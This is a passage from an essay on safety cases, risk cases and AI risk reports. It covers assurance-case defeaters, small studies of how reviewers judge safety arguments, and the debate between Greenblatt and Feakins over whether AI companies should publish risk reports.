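Another reply is to require a search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 does this through counterclaims and counter-cases. The finished case has to record the defeaters and the answers to them. An author could still list weak objections and rebut them, so a reader should ask who looked for defeaters and how hard they tried. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should make a reader more confident than before anyone raised it. It probably should if capable critics were free to raise any objection and found nothing more serious.

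The most direct reply is to argue the opposite case. *The Nimrod Review* proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were never meant to accompany safety cases. This is a weak objection to using both, because the ministry was considering risk cases as a replacement. The dissent report in OpenAI's training guidelines serves much the same purpose as a risk case.

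### What the studies have tested

There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. HSE's 1995 evaluation of the offshore regulations, for example, had no comparable group of platforms not subject to the regulations. Other studies have tested ways of judging safety cases, which is a narrower question.

Graydon and Holloway describe two small studies. In one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The students' answers differed from the results of a mathematical technique by about as much. This is encouraging for the technique, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to calibrate it. The repeated judgments also show that a single reviewer may give a noticeably different verdict on a second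 reading.

In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and then asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Some may have agreed out of politeness, and the experts had no measurements of accuracy on which to base their answers.

Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. This helps explain why few companies use such methods, but it doesn't show whether they work.

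None of these studies tested whether reviewers find more faults in a GSN or CAE diagram than in ordinary prose. Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing one flawed argument in both forms and randomly assigning each reviewer to one of them. If 50% of prose readers and 65% of diagram readers would spot a planted fault, the trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could use fewer people if each reviewer looked for several faults.

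It is much harder to test whether safety cases prevent accidents. Serious accidents are rare, companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, and regulators who demand safety cases also send inspectors, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Graydon and Holloway propose a historical study to check whether systems with higher confidence scores went on to have fewer accidents. For now, the argument for drawing diagrams depends mainly on engineers' experience with them.

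### Should AI companies report evidence instead?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies the worry about bias to AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, making them worse at finding the truth because they would be trying to argue that the model is safe. He thinks the problem is worse in AI because a company that couldn't write a good safety case would very probably publish a bad one rather than stop.

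Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports that gather the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that there isn't enough evidence to rule out. The reports would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Experts with no financial ties to the company would review them, ask for missing information and comment publicly on anything the company had removed.

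Greenblatt considers a strong objection to his own proposal, which is that AI companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. A lack of evidence is a reason to pause if the companies bear the burden of proof, but it can seem like permission to continue if they only have to report what they know. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on the developer, but doubts that the complaint "their safety case was poorly done" would ever provoke strong action. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

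Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", an old complaint among safety engineers about documents used only to approve what a company has already decided. They argue that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies only to safety cases done badly. Their reply answers the claim that arguments and evidence are rivals, but not Greenblatt's point about incentives. The Nimrod case shows that even an industry with long experience can produce paper safety.

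Greenblatt's objection is strongest where nobody can refuse a bad safety case, as with frontier models in Britain. Offshore operators have a reason to find flaws before their regulator does, because it can refuse their safety case. Writing a safety case can also draw attention to problems. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* started thinking about the danger of many AI models sharing the same faults only by working out what a complete safety case would need.

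Risk reports have their own weaknesses. Greenblatt admits that companies would still face pressure to play down their concerns, and one reader of his article doubted that a new name would make anyone more candid. Anthropic has since published risk reports, the first of them 104 pages long. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that report, says that it leaves out several risks and should include a section explaining why. A safety case would have required Anthropic to claim that its list of risks was complete, and critics could have challenged that claim directly.
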